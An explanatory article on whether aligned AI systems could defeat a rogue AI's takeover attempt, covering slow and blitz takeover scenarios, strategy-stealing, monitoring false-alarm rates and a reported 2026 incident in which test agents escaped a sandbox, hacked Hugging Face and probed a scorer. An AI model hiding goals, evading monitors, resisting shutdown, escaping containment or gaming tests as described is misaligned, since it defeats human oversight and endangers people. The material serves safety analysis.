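# Could aligned AI systems stop a single rogue AI's takeover attempt?

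## What does the claim say, and what would count as stopping a rogue AI?

AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which an artificial intelligence gains power over humanity that humans cannot take back. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, consider it one of the worst possible outcomes of the technology. Many early accounts described one very capable machine against unaided humans. Several companies now build capable systems and run them at the same time, and accounts involving more than one capable AI have become more common.

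According to the claim, if one AI system turns against the people who run it and tries to seize power, thousands of others about as capable will still be working for their human operators. Together, these systems will have far more computers, money and legal authority than the rogue. They will watch for signs of trouble, trace it to its source, and shut the rogue down or block its actions, roughly as police forces and banks deal with criminals today. On this view, humanity can live with a few unsafe AIs, provided that most are safe and the safe ones help stop the others.

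Whether this claim is true matters because nobody can guarantee that every AI will be safe. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued that even people who knew how to build a safe superintelligent AI (one smarter than humans across the board) might be unable to stop others from building a dangerous one.

### The terms

A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues a goal its developers and operators did not authorize and that resists or evades correction. A program that misreads an instruction and deletes the wrong files has malfunctioned, but it has not gone rogue if it stops when its operator tells it to. Bengio instead defined a "potentially rogue AI" as any autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans, whoever gave it its goals. This includes a system whose owner orders it to kill, which he thought the simplest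 scenario to understand. Under the first definition, such a system is not rogue because it is obeying its owner, who is at fault. The defenders would face much the same fight either way, except that an owner who wants the attack will not help them switch the system off.

An aligned AI tries to do what its legitimate human operators want. Being aligned doesn't imply that it is free to act without them or that it is good at fighting. For example, an aligned system that spots an attack on a stranger's network may only be allowed to report it. The defenders therefore include both the aligned AIs and the people and institutions that direct them, and the group can act only as quickly as those people allow.

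A takeover attempt is a bid by an AI to gain power over humanity that humans could not reverse. By this definition, defenders would have stopped a takeover if governments recovered and shut the rogue AI down, even if it had first blacked out a region or killed a great many people. An AI could also succeed without conquering everything. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* gives a deliberately simple example in which an AI kills one percent of the world's population, some 80 million people, and scares the rest into submission.

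The phrase "one rogue AI" is ambiguous because a developer can train a model once and then run a very large number of separate instances of it. If one instance goes wrong, perhaps because of a strange instruction, the others can still oppose it. If training gave the model a hidden goal, every instance has that goal, and the rogue may be one of the most widely used systems in the world. It would be even worse if most systems, including those of rival developers, went wrong together because they shared training methods or weaknesses. Few aligned AIs would be left to defend against such a correlated failure, so the claim applies only when a minority of AIs are rogue.

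### Two forms of attempt

Takeover scenarios vary a great deal in detail, and there is no historical case to check them against. Two patterns recur, which differ in how capable the AI is and how long it can wait before acting.

In the slow pattern, the developers release the AI, it works well, and people come to depend on it. It spreads through businesses and perhaps into government and military systems while hiding its goals. It uses this access to gather physical resources, for instance by directing the construction of automated factories. It strikes only once it is strong enough to end resistance quickly, say with an engineered pathogen or a large robotic force, combined with an attack on military command. Until then, much of what it does may be legal and look like ordinary business.

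In the "blitz," the rogue AI is a weaker system. It may be much faster than people and far better at hacking, but it plans ahead only about as well as a human and has no established place in the economy. It breaks out during development or soon afterwards and uses what already exists. It could launch mass cyberattacks on power, finance and communications, sabotage industrial equipment, blackmail people, or try to get somebody to synthesize a known pathogen. Its immediate aim would probably be disorder, which helps it survive. Where it has no robots, it can pay or threaten people to act for it.

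An AI might attempt a takeover that will probably fail because developers replace their models often, and waiting only helps an AI that expects to be around later. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds today, *s* the chance that the AI survives with its goals intact until a better moment, and *q* its chance of success at that moment. An AI that cares only about success does better to act now whenever *p* is greater than *s* × *q*. For example, if *p* = 1%, *s* = 1% and *q* = 50%, waiting gives the AI a 0.5% chance of success, half its chance if it acts today.

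The AI could raise *s* by building its own successor and passing its goals on. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* gives an argument from Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues that this may not work. To be sure the successor would share its goals, the AI would have to solve the alignment problem itself, in secret. If that problem is still hard, a system of roughly human ability may reasonably prefer to flee. An AI might also attempt a blitz by mistake, because it overrates its chances or because it wants something well short of world power and fails to see where its actions lead.

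Defenders may have years to stop a slow takeover attempt, but they may not realize that one is under way. Everyone notices a blitz, but defenders may have only days or hours to stop it.

### The steps of a defense

To stop an attempt of either kind, the defenders have to get through five steps:

1. Notice that something is wrong.
2. Identify the cause: which system is responsible, where it is running, and whether a human is behind it.
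3. Decide what to do. Somebody with the authority to choose has to choose, often before the facts are clear.
4. Act, with tools that reach the rogue and do less damage than it would.
5. Finish before the rogue's gains become irreversible.

RAND, an American think tank, has simulated part of this sequence. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which participants acted as a committee of the US National Security Council and advised the President on a global cyberattack. The responses they favored depended on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI agent or someone else, and those responses were incompatible with one another, so noticing the attack did them limited good until they could identify its source. They got the answer in the second turn, about a week later in game time, when RAND told them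 that uncontrolled AI agents with no known motive were spreading through digital infrastructure worldwide. Many participants thought that if rogue agents really were the cause, the agents had already spread so far that an effective response might be nearly impossible.

The designers wrote both the week's delay and the extent of the spread into the scenario, so the exercise is not evidence about how likely such a defeat would be. It does illustrate how a delay in identification leaves less time for everything after it.

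Acting can be hard even for defenders who know exactly what they face. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three extreme measures against a rogue AI that has already spread around the globe: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (a burst of energy that damages electronics over a wide area and can be produced by a nuclear explosion), a shutdown of the global Internet, and the release of specialized AI tools against the rogue. Only the specialized tools resemble good AIs defeating a bad one. A pulse or a shutdown would also hit the computers and connections that the defenders' own AIs depend on, and so might disable many of those AIs.

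Because each step depends on the ones before it, defenders can have good odds at every step and still run a worrying risk of failing overall. If they have a 95% chance of completing each step, given that they completed the previous ones, they will complete all five about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Having many defenders helps with some steps much more than with others. If three independent monitors each miss one attack in five, all three will miss the same attack less than 1% of the time (0.2³ = 0.008). But a hundred monitors won't speed up the third step if they all report to one official who has to give the order. Defenders can sometimes recover from a missed step. If they overlook a slow attempt in its first year, for example, they may catch it in its third. Still, a bad enough failure at any one step can lose the contest, even if the defenders would have done well at the others.

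### One attempt or every attempt

Defeating one takeover attempt does not end the danger. If copies of the rogue AI survive on a few hidden computers, it can try again, and other developers can produce other rogues. So "stopping a rogue AI" can mean defeating a particular attempt, or the much broader task of defeating every attempt that any rogue AI ever makes.

If the defenders stop each attempt with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that they stop all *n* attempts is *pⁿ*. With a 99% chance of stopping each attempt, their chance of stopping all of 100 attempts is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. They would therefore more likely than not fail at least once. Their chance of stopping every attempt falls below 50% at the 69th. To have a 95% chance of stopping all 100, they would need about a 99.95% chance of stopping each one.

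Independence is a strong assumption, and the answer changes a lot without it. If the 1% is instead the chance of a single hidden flaw that defeats the defense every time, and the defense always works without that flaw, the chance of stopping all hundred attempts is 99%. If the defenders learn, so that the risk starts at 1% and halves after each attempt they defeat, the total risk stays at about 2% however many attempts follow. But a later rogue will probably be more capable than an earlier one and can study how the earlier one failed. Whether the risk per attempt falls faster than new attempts arrive matters more than the 37%.

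The number of attempts depends on how many people can build or release a dangerous system. Bengio warned that once a recipe for a rogue AI is generally accessible, one or a few people who want mass death are enough. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* distinguishes containing an AI at its source, in the laboratory that makes it, from containing it at the point where it tries to do harm. Containment at the source protects the world only from laboratories that practice it, and a careless or malicious person can remove the safeguards from a capable open model, one that anyone may download and modify. A defense at the point of harm, if one is possible, would work against anybody's AI, including one that faithfully serves a criminal or a hostile state. But according to the essay, the necessary security work could take years, which is too long if AI capabilities rise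 quickly.

### From active shields to many AIs

The idea of using machines to guard against other machines long predates today's AI systems. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described molecular nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom, and warned of tiny machines that copy themselves without limit. He proposed "active shields", automated defenses that would hunt down dangerous replicators somewhat as white blood cells hunt down bacteria. He expected AI to help design and strengthen these shields and so multiply the advantages defenders traditionally have.

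People who took the proposal seriously soon raised questions that remain open. In a message to a mailing list, *Re: Hanson antiproliferation method?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997) asked whether anybody knew of work on the feasibility of active shields. Drexler had told him that he believed a stable situation was possible. Another message, *Re: Active Shields/Paradox/Drexler on AI Shields* (January 2001), argued that the concept was useless unless the shield AI controlled weapons superior to all others. It added that several AIs might or might not be safer than one. John Robert Marlow raised a problem of timing in 2004 on the website Nanotechnology Now. A response fast enough to work would leave no time to verify the threat, and a mistaken launch could kill millions. Letting a machine decide, for the sake of speed, would expose everyone to its errors or malice.

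By 2015 the idea relied much less on nanotechnology. Sam Altman, who co-founded the AI company OpenAI that year, compared the situation to a society in which most people are good and can contain the occasional Dr. Evil. In remarks that the electronics magazine Elektor printed, he predicted that a large number of AIs would work against the few people who misused the technology. He thought it much less probable that one AI would end up a billion times as powerful as anything else. He expected protection to come from the number of AIs in ordinary people's hands, rather than from the purpose-built shield Drexler had imagined. Drexler's term is still used, as in the heading "Multipolar Active Shields" in Foresight Institute's book chapter *Defend Against Physical Threats*, where "multipolar" refers to a world in which many actors hold power.

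Opinion on the reply falls into three broad camps. The first expects defenders to win by default, because good systems will outnumber bad ones and people will routinely use them for protection. Altman's remarks are typical of this view. The second thinks defenders can win, but only if they prepare. Participants in RAND's exercise leaned this way when they asked for rapid AI and cyber analysis, sturdier infrastructure and a detailed response plan before a crisis. The third expects defenders to lose to a sufficiently capable rogue AI, however they prepare.

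## Why might the aligned majority be expected to win?

The optimistic case starts with the defenders having a much larger share of the world's resources than the rogue AI. This doesn't guarantee that they would win, since small groups have beaten large ones before. People who expect the defenders to win usually also argue, for differing reasons, that each unit of the defenders' resources would count for about as much as a unit of the rogue's.

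### Police and rivals

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has defended the idea for about ten years. In a Facebook post that Muehlhauser (2016) quoted in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, he suggested that people could respond to a malevolent general-purpose AI by building a narrow AI designed only to destroy it. He expected the narrow AI to win if the two had equal computing power, because it could devote all its resources to the fight while the other AI was also trying to take over the world. LeCun described the post as not really serious, and Muehlhauser did not respond to this argument.

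LeCun made the same argument in 2019, without the joke, in an online discussion preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He wrote that the second machine would "win every time" with similar computing resources, because "specialized machines always beat general ones." The neuroscientist Tony Zador added that people might build protector robots at least as well armed as the robots they guarded against, which would make killing humans a risky plan for any machine. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about badly specified goals, called the suggestion "frankly terrifying." Bengio took Russell's concern to be that the protectors would carry weapons and might themselves be misaligned. LeCun replied that he had in mind something closer to police than to an army, with jurisdiction over AI systems only.

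By 2024, Yann LeCun was arguing that a population of good AIs would counter rogue ones. In a March interview, published by the Lex Fridman Podcast as *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he said that superintelligence would not arrive in a single event. Developers would first build systems about as smart as a cat or a parrot and improve them step by step, learning to add guardrails as they went. Many groups would do this work, and some would produce safe systems. If another group's system went rogue, it would be "my smart AI police against your rogue AI." When the journalist Billy Perrigo asked about a person who deliberately gives an AI the goal of dominating others, LeCun answered that smarter, good AIs would take it down. Perrigo objected that police have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have if anyone could download a powerful AI. LeCun replied that Americans can buy guns, yet police in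 most of the country still have a legal monopoly on force.

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had escaped test environments and hacked into other systems, as Egan (2026) reported in *Godfather of AI*. This didn't change LeCun's mind. He blamed badly sealed test environments, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, which drew on the interview in Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026).

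LeCun's point about specialists holds best where the rules stay fixed, as in his 2016 example of chess, which a cheap toy could already play better than most people. A rogue AI can switch to a kind of attack that a specialist wasn't built to stop. If the defending system is an expert at finding malicious software, the rogue can bribe a technician instead. A defending force that could counter any method the rogue chose would need to be fairly general itself.

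His point about concentration of effort can also work against the defenders. Most aligned AIs will spend their time writing software, answering customers and running factories. Suppose the defenders control 99 units of resources and the rogue controls one. If they put 1% of their resources into security, that is 0.99 units, slightly less than the rogue has. They can commit much more once they notice the takeover attempt, so the size of their advantage depends on when they notice. The rogue also has to use some of its resources to hide and keep itself running. Even a large advantage might not be enough, because an attacker has to succeed only once, as the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said on a conference panel in August 2026.

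LeCun's police would work for people, but David Brin, a physicist and science fiction author, doubts that people could supervise such a force for long, because soon only AIs will be quick enough to catch other AIs cheating. In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, Brin (2023) complained that nearly everyone pictures AI as a corporate slave, an ever-expanding blob or a single all-powerful "skynet." In WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, he proposed instead making AIs into separate individuals of roughly equal strength that compete with each other. He thinks powerful people have only ever been restrained by competition between elites, such as lawyers checking other lawyers and companies checking other companies.

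Each of Brin's AIs would have a registered name and a "soul kernel," identifying software on one particular physical computer, so that others could confirm its identity. An AI that exposed a misbehaving rival might receive more memory, processing power or access to physical resources. People and AIs would refuse to do business with any system that failed the identity check, and Brin expects such refusals to spread much faster than legislation. His proposal requires only that the AIs want the reward more than they want to protect one another, while LeCun's requires them to share human values.

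Brin's scheme would do more against a slow takeover than a fast one. An AI that builds up power through ordinary commerce needs customers and suppliers and loses a lot if they shun it, while one that runs on stolen computers can do without them. The scheme also fits poorly with an industry in which one company runs many instances of the same model, since those instances are hardly separate individuals. A Foresight Institute page traces the idea of great minds holding each other to account back to Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children*. It also quotes Michael Anissimov's reply to an earlier piece by Brin, which objected that many possible minds might not care about an invitation to join human society. Brin ends his essay by admitting that he doesn't know whether his proposal will work, though he thinks nothing else can.

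### Copying the rogue's strategy

LeCun and Brin both assume that a majority of good or competing AIs would translate into a majority of power. Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, tried to say exactly when that follows. Christiano is an alignment researcher, and his argument goes like this:

1. An unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources. Humans, with the AIs that work for them, control 99%.
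2. The humans divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the unaligned AI.
3. Each group adopts whatever strategy the unaligned AI would use to gain influence.
4. There are now 100 players with equal resources and equally good strategies. By symmetry, each can expect the same share of the total, or one hundredth.
5. The 99 human groups together can therefore expect 99% of the influence over the future.

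The symmetry step comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In a unit-sum game, the players' payoffs always add up to one, so anything one player gains, the others lose. The term "strategy-stealing" also comes from game theory. It refers to a proof that the first player in some symmetric games can always avoid losing, because the first player could use any winning strategy the second player had.

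The argument depends mostly on step 3. The strategy-stealing assumption is that a human group of similar size can match any strategy an unaligned AI could use and gain a similar amount of "flexible" influence. Christiano added "flexible" because humans haven't decided what they want in the long run. An AI that wants only to make paperclips can immediately use every mine it acquires to make them. People need influence they can keep and use later for goals they haven't chosen yet, such as money. If the unaligned AI gets rich by trading, an aligned AI can trade in the same way and put the profits in its owner's account.

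The conclusion concerns an average, which matters a great deal for a takeover attempt. If players can divide influence smoothly, an expected share of 99% for the aligned AIs may mean that the rogue ends up owning 1% of the world, which people could live with. If the winner takes everything, it means a 1% chance that the rogue takes everything. A takeover attempt is much closer to the second case, and even a 1% risk adds up over many attempts.

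Christiano thinks the majority would do better than this, because the 99 groups can combine to stop the minority instead of competing separately. A rogue with 1% of the resources can't copy that strategy, because it is too small to overpower the rest. So if step 3 holds, the symmetrical argument gives roughly the worst result the defenders should expect, and they can do much better by cooperating.

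Christiano does not think the assumption is strictly true, but he treats it as a reasonable starting point and looks for ways it fails. In the comments on his post, the computer engineer Wei Dai suggested that "assumption" was a misleading word for something people would have to work to make true. Dai wrote that if the work proved too hard, it would make more sense to seek a lead big enough to prevent anyone from building an unaligned AI, or to get the world's governments to coordinate. Christiano agreed that the research goal needed a better name.

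### Growth and shares

A majority today is worth little if the minority grows faster. Suppose that the rogue starts with resources *R* and doubles them every *a* months, while the defenders start with *D* and double theirs every *b* months. After *t* months they hold *R* × 2^(*t*/*a*) and *D* × 2^(*t*/*b*). If *a* and *b* are equal, the ratio between the two never changes, and a rogue with 1% of the total still has 1% however long the growth continues. If the rogue grows faster, the two sides are level after

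*t* = log₂(*D*/*R*) ÷ (1/*a* − 1/*b*) months.

If the rogue has a 1% share, *D*/*R* is 99 and its base-2 logarithm is about 6.63. If the rogue doubles every month and the defenders every four months, it catches up after 6.63 ÷ 0.75, or just under nine months.

| Rogue's starting share | Rogue doubles every | Defenders double every | Months until parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 month | 1 month | Never |
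| 1% | 1 month | 4 months | 8.8 |
| 1% | 1 month | 2 months | 13.3 |
| 0.01% | 1 month | 4 months | 17.7 |
| 1% | 3 months | 4 months | 80 |

Cutting the rogue's starting share by a factor of a hundred only doubles the time the defenders have, while slowing its growth from doubling every month to doubling every three months multiplies that time by nine. Defenders who can't match a rogue's growth would therefore benefit from slowing it, for instance by keeping the rogue away from data centers, even if they can't find every copy.

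In the nine-month case, the rogue would have to grow about 460-fold to reach parity, and would then own more than four and a half times everything the defenders had at the start. No economy of mines and factories has ever grown nearly that fast. Such growth is more plausible in software, where a better algorithm can multiply what the same computers accomplish, or through theft. Theft is quicker because the defenders lose whatever the rogue gains. If the total stays fixed, a rogue that starts with 1% and doubles its share every month holds half of everything in under six months.

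Growth also may not be steadily exponential. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that exponential growth preserves existing ratios of power, while faster-than-exponential growth widens any lead. He said the worst case would be a sudden leap, such as an algorithm that lets its discoverer find all the other improvements before anyone else. Faster-than-exponential growth could help the defenders if they pooled their 99% and grew as one large actor, but it would hurt them if they were 99 rivals who shared nothing and the rogue was slightly ahead of each.

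### Where copying breaks down

Christiano listed eleven ways in which strategy-stealing could fail, and Lukas Finnveden sorted most of them into a few groups in a comment on the post. Some goals may be easier to gather influence for than others. The real world isn't a unit-sum game, so a player can gain by threatening to destroy things. And people want to stay alive and sane as well as to have influence over the distant future.

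Some of the eleven, such as the drift of human values over generations, would hardly matter in a struggle that lasts months. These ones would:

| Failure | How it could help a rogue AI |
|---|---|
| Alignment is difficult | People can build strong AIs but can't make them pursue human aims, so the defenders have nothing equal to the rogue. |
| Human fragility | People need food and clean air, which the rogue can do without. |
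| Persuasion | The rogue can deceive or win over the people who direct the defenders. |
| Threats | The rogue can demand concessions in exchange for sparing what people value. |
| Recklessness | The rogue accepts risks of general disaster that people would refuse. |
| Unity | Copies of the rogue pursue one simple goal, while the defenders first have to agree on theirs. |
| Other preferences | People spend resources on living well, and have legal and moral scruples. |

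Christiano considered the difficulty of alignment the most important way his argument could fail. The claim that good AIs could stop a bad one partly assumes this problem away, since it starts with an aligned majority. But developers might manage to align weak systems and fail with strong ones, or need extra months to align each new generation. The aligned systems would then outnumber the rogue but all be somewhat less capable than it. Persuasion and disunity also look more serious in a fight than in the long economic competition that the original argument describes. A rogue that confuses a handful of officials for a week may gain a great deal in a contest lasting a month but very little in one lasting a century.

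Wei Dai argued that corrigibility, which many researchers want for safety, could put aligned AI systems at a disadvantage. A corrigible AI accepts correction from its users and lets them stay in charge. But users may fail to understand a complicated plan, and an AI that does only what its user can understand can't carry out a strategy that is beyond human understanding. An unaligned AI has no such limit. Dai saw a basic tension between respecting what the user currently wants and competing successfully over the long term, and he thought it left unclear how strategy-stealing could work at all. He also suggested that an unaligned AI might deliberately choose methods so cruel that its opponents would refuse to copy them. Christiano was unsure whether that was possible.

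In answer to the main objection, Christiano argued that the aligned AI would run the same kind of search for good plans as the unaligned one, rather than watch it and imitate its moves. The search would use everything the unaligned AI could work out about which resources are useful. The user wouldn't have to choose each step, and could give an instruction as broad as "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want." Developers would train the AI on the judgments of an even smarter AI, so its abilities wouldn't stop at the user's own level. Even an AI that understood nothing about its user, he wrote, could look for strategies that serve many different long-term goals, and should do no worse than that.

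Dai pressed Christiano on how this affects human control. An AI that serves what its user would want after ideal reflection might conclude that the user would then want it to keep running, and so resist when the actual user tries to shut it down. Christiano conceded that, for robustness, people may want to enforce corrigibility in every case, even where reflection would favor something else.

That concession means the operators of defensive AIs must either veto every plan they don't understand, and risk losing to an opponent that has no such rule, or approve such plans and become less able to tell a loyal system from a rogue that is pretending. How serious this problem is depends on the task. A technician can confirm that a patch has closed a security hole, or that a server has shut down, without knowing how the AI worked out what to do. Nobody can check a ten-year plan for gaining economic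 influence in the same way. Dai's objection is therefore a bigger problem for the defense against a slow takeover, where the contest is mostly about long-term position, than for the defense against a blitz, where people can see the results of many of the necessary actions.

### Whether the defenders will have strong AIs at all

None of this helps if no other AI is nearly as capable as the first one able to take over. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI alignment research, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that a sufficiently intelligent system would have little difficulty gaining overwhelming power without relying on human infrastructure. In his example, an AI emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, gets an unwitting person to mix the resulting proteins, and uses them to build molecular machinery that kills everyone at about the same moment, without a visible war or a second chance for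 humanity. In this scenario, the other AIs are either too weak to matter or, if they are equally intelligent, have better reasons to cooperate with the rogue than with humans.

Christiano responded the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He shared much of Yudkowsky's worry about AI takeover but thought this scenario very unlikely. He argued that slightly weaker AIs will exist before any AI can overpower humanity with nanotechnology. Developers constantly train their systems to do impressive things, which discourages them from hiding their abilities. The weaker systems will therefore have been openly doing slightly less impressive research. By the time the dangerous system appears, they will have either transformed human science and technology or killed people by more ordinary means.

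The second possibility is not reassuring, so Christiano's reply only partly supports the defenders' case. It adds the idea that aligned AIs can protect people simply by getting to opportunities first. He wrote of aligned systems consuming the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might have used to grow explosively. If aligned systems have already fixed the easy security holes and claimed the easy profits, a rogue AI has much less to exploit. On this account, the defenders don't need one decisive act against it.

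The two men differ most over how smoothly AI abilities will grow. A rogue will meet defenders nearly as capable as itself if each new system is only a little better than the last, but not if one system leaps far ahead. Even smooth progress may not be enough for the defenders to win. In a 2025 comment, Yudkowsky asked people who rely on it why nobody had built an AI that could talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before AI began to induce it. The question is fair, but companies had much less reason to prepare for a harm that affected a limited number of users than they would for a threat to everybody.

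Vitalik Buterin (2025) addressed the same dispute in *My response to AI 2027*, a reply to the scenario *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In the scenario's pessimistic ending, an AI called Consensus-1 gains control of the world and, in mid-2030, secretly infects most of humanity with engineered pathogens, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Buterin objected that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defenses stay about where they were. Yet in the same scenario, medicine cures cancer and perhaps aging by 2029. He wrote that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and air filters in people's buildings.

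Buterin guessed that cleaner air might cut transmission of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, that people learning of an infection within hours and isolating themselves might cut it by a factor of 3, and that stronger immune defenses might cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would reduce transmission about 18-fold. He gave a range of 10 to 20 and said this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. Whether it would stop measles depends on where in that range the true figure lies. In a population without immunity, one person with measles typically infects 12 to 18 others. An 18-fold reduction brings that to one or fewer, so outbreaks shrink, but a tenfold reduction leaves it above one and the disease keeps spreading. An AI could also design a disease more contagious than measles.

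On hacking, he expects software developers with good AI tools eventually to find their own bugs before release, although an attacker who gets such a tool first would have an advantage for a while. To counter persuasion, he wants people to have their own AI, so that a superintelligent persuader faces "you plus a slightly less Wildly Superintelligent analyzer." He thinks all this works only if local authorities control their own physical security, the hostile AI can't hack all of their defenses at once, and it doesn't control information so completely that nobody tries to resist. Even an imperfect defense may deter an AI that already holds a comfortable position, if an attack has a good chance of at least partly failing.

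In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) replied that nobody in the scenario's pessimistic ending learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so there is no friendly AI to analyze the persuader's messages or design the filters. Abram Demski made a related objection in the same discussion. The best AIs in that ending all belong to one coalition, which would also be inventing the defenses, and they could fail to produce any defense that threatened their plans or produce a poor version. Both points are right about *AI 2027*, but they describe a world in which most of the strong AIs are already hostile. They are reasons to doubt that there would be an aligned majority, but they don't show what such a majority could or couldn't do.

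Kokotajlo worried about timing even if most AIs were aligned. He thought a friendly AI six months behind the rogue would probably lose, because the stronger system could find a strategy the other had missed or sabotage its countermeasures. He would be more hopeful if several companies were within three months of the leader and at least one of them had an aligned AI. He doubted that one would, because he expected the extra work of alignment to delay a company by more than three months. Tom Davidson, another participant, thought a six-month lag would be fine, because a rogue that had to build factories and robots before it could do without people would need years. In that time, the friendly AI would reach the abilities the rogue has now.

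Buterin accepts that defense becomes unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else. So he wants advanced AI to spread widely enough to maintain a balance of power, and he regards a race by American laboratories to beat China as dangerous. He also prefers defenses that "armor the sheep" to those that "hunt down all the wolves," because a powerful AI could take over a worldwide surveillance system and turn it against the people it was supposed to protect. Kokotajlo agrees that armor is better where people can have it, but he points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, since they can't give everyone body armor. He thinks it essential that the most powerful AIs at any time be aligned, even if some weaker ones are not.

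## Would the defenders notice the attempt?

Aligned AIs can't use their greater numbers against a rogue AI until someone notices it, and a rogue that keeps growing in the meantime gets harder to stop.

### What a rogue AI leaves behind

An AI runs on physical computers, and most of what it does leaves some record there. A large model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, take up a lot of storage, so copying them to another site sends an unusual amount of data over a network. Each running copy uses processors that somebody pays for. Rented servers appear on bills, and payments to human helpers usually pass through a bank or a cryptocurrency exchange. An AI trying to break into other computers generally has to explore them first, and their owners can log its attempts to connect.

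None of these signs proves much by itself. Companies move models between data centers all the time, and a sudden jump in computing use may only mean that a product has become popular. A patient rogue can therefore make its preparations look like its job. An AI that manages servers has good reason to create backup copies, and one that handles purchasing has good reason to open accounts. But an AI that never takes more than its job plausibly requires will gain power slowly.

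The fictional case of LogiCore-7 shows how an AI might disguise a takeover attempt and how defenders might see through it. A consortium of technology companies builds a capable AI and, under commercial pressure, releases it after it passes the consortium's alignment tests. The AI does its assigned work very well, but the tests have missed a flaw in its goal, and its real aim is to gain as much control over its network as it can. Routine checks find nothing wrong when it plants copies of itself in neighboring systems, which it describes as protection against faults, or when it gets into the control systems of partner companies' warehouses, which it describes as an efficiency measure.

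Two other monitors notice the attempt. A separate security organization's monitor detects more encrypted traffic than usual between the AI's servers and the warehouse controls. The other compares computing use across many large AI systems and finds that LogiCore-7 uses far too much computing power to duplicate itself. Both alerts reach a crisis center, where other AIs combine them, forecast what LogiCore-7 might do next and draft a response. Human operators then cut off its servers, patch the security holes it used and eventually shut it down.

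The scenario's ending is stipulated, so it isn't evidence that defenders would win. The scenario is more useful as a list of what they would need: someone able to watch several companies at once, someone with the authority to disconnect those companies, and alerts that arrive before the AI has gained much power. The story leaves out false alarms, since both of the alerts the crisis center gets are real.

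### A thousand false alarms for each real one

Suppose that a million AI agents are at work and one of them is rogue. A monitor catches 99% of rogues and wrongly flags only 0.1% of ordinary agents, which sounds excellent. It will most likely flag the rogue, but it will also flag about 1,000 of the 999,999 others. The chance that any given alarm is real is

0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.001 × 999,999) ≈ 0.001,

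or about one in a thousand. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. When the thing one is looking for is very rare, even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than true ones.

A second check helps a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first monitor's. In the table, every check has the same error rates and examines only the agents the previous check flagged.

| Checks passed through | Expected rogues still flagged | Ordinary agents still flagged | Chance that an alarm is real |
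|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 999,999 | 0.0001% |
| One | 0.99 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Two | 0.98 | 1 | 49% |
| Three | 0.97 | 0.001 | 99.9% |

The defenders lose only a little of their chance of catching the rogue at each stage, but they also lose time. If a trained person needs half an hour to investigate an alarm, a thousand alarms require 500 hours of work. Ten investigators working without a break would finish in 50 hours and, if they took the alarms in random order, would reach the real one after about 25 hours on average. If the monitor produces a thousand new alarms every day, the investigators will never catch up.

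AI reviewers could do this work in minutes, but they may repeat the first monitor's mistakes, especially if both are built on the same model. If the reviewer also wrongly flags half of the ordinary agents that the monitor wrongly flagged, about 500 false alarms remain, and only about one in 500 of the remaining alarms is real.

Defenders could also pause every flagged agent immediately and investigate afterwards. Pausing 1,000 agents for half an hour each day would take up about 0.002% of the working time of a million agents running around the clock. Nobody would notice the pause if the agents were writing software or answering customers. But pausing an agent that is balancing a power grid could disrupt the supply, and a rogue would have good reason to seek that kind of work. People who have dismissed 900 false alarms are also likely to look less carefully at the next one.

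Many agents going rogue together would be far easier to recognize than one working quietly. With 700 rogues among the million, the same monitor would produce about 693 real alarms and 999 false ones, so roughly four in ten alarms would be real.

The assumed 99% is also optimistic for a patient rogue, because a monitor's builders can only measure its success on the kinds of bad behavior they thought to test. But a patient rogue also gives the monitor more time to catch it. If a monitor has a 1% chance of catching it in any one week, and the weeks are independent, the chance of catching it is 41% within a year and 65% within two. If the rogue has found a permanent blind spot, however, its risk of being caught doesn't grow with time.

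### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It had switched off some safeguards that could have hidden the models' full ability. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They escaped from their closed test environment onto the Internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 700 agents took part, mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. The agents weren't trying to seize power, but people still had to notice the unauthorized activity before they could respond to it.

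Hugging Face noticed first, with help from AI. The company uses a language model to sort through its security signals, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that connecting several of those signals exposed the break-in. The agents first extracted confidential data early on Saturday, July 11. Their last recorded action was on the afternoon of Monday, July 13, after the security team had cut network access. On July 16, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but the company didn't know which model was responsible or who was running it.

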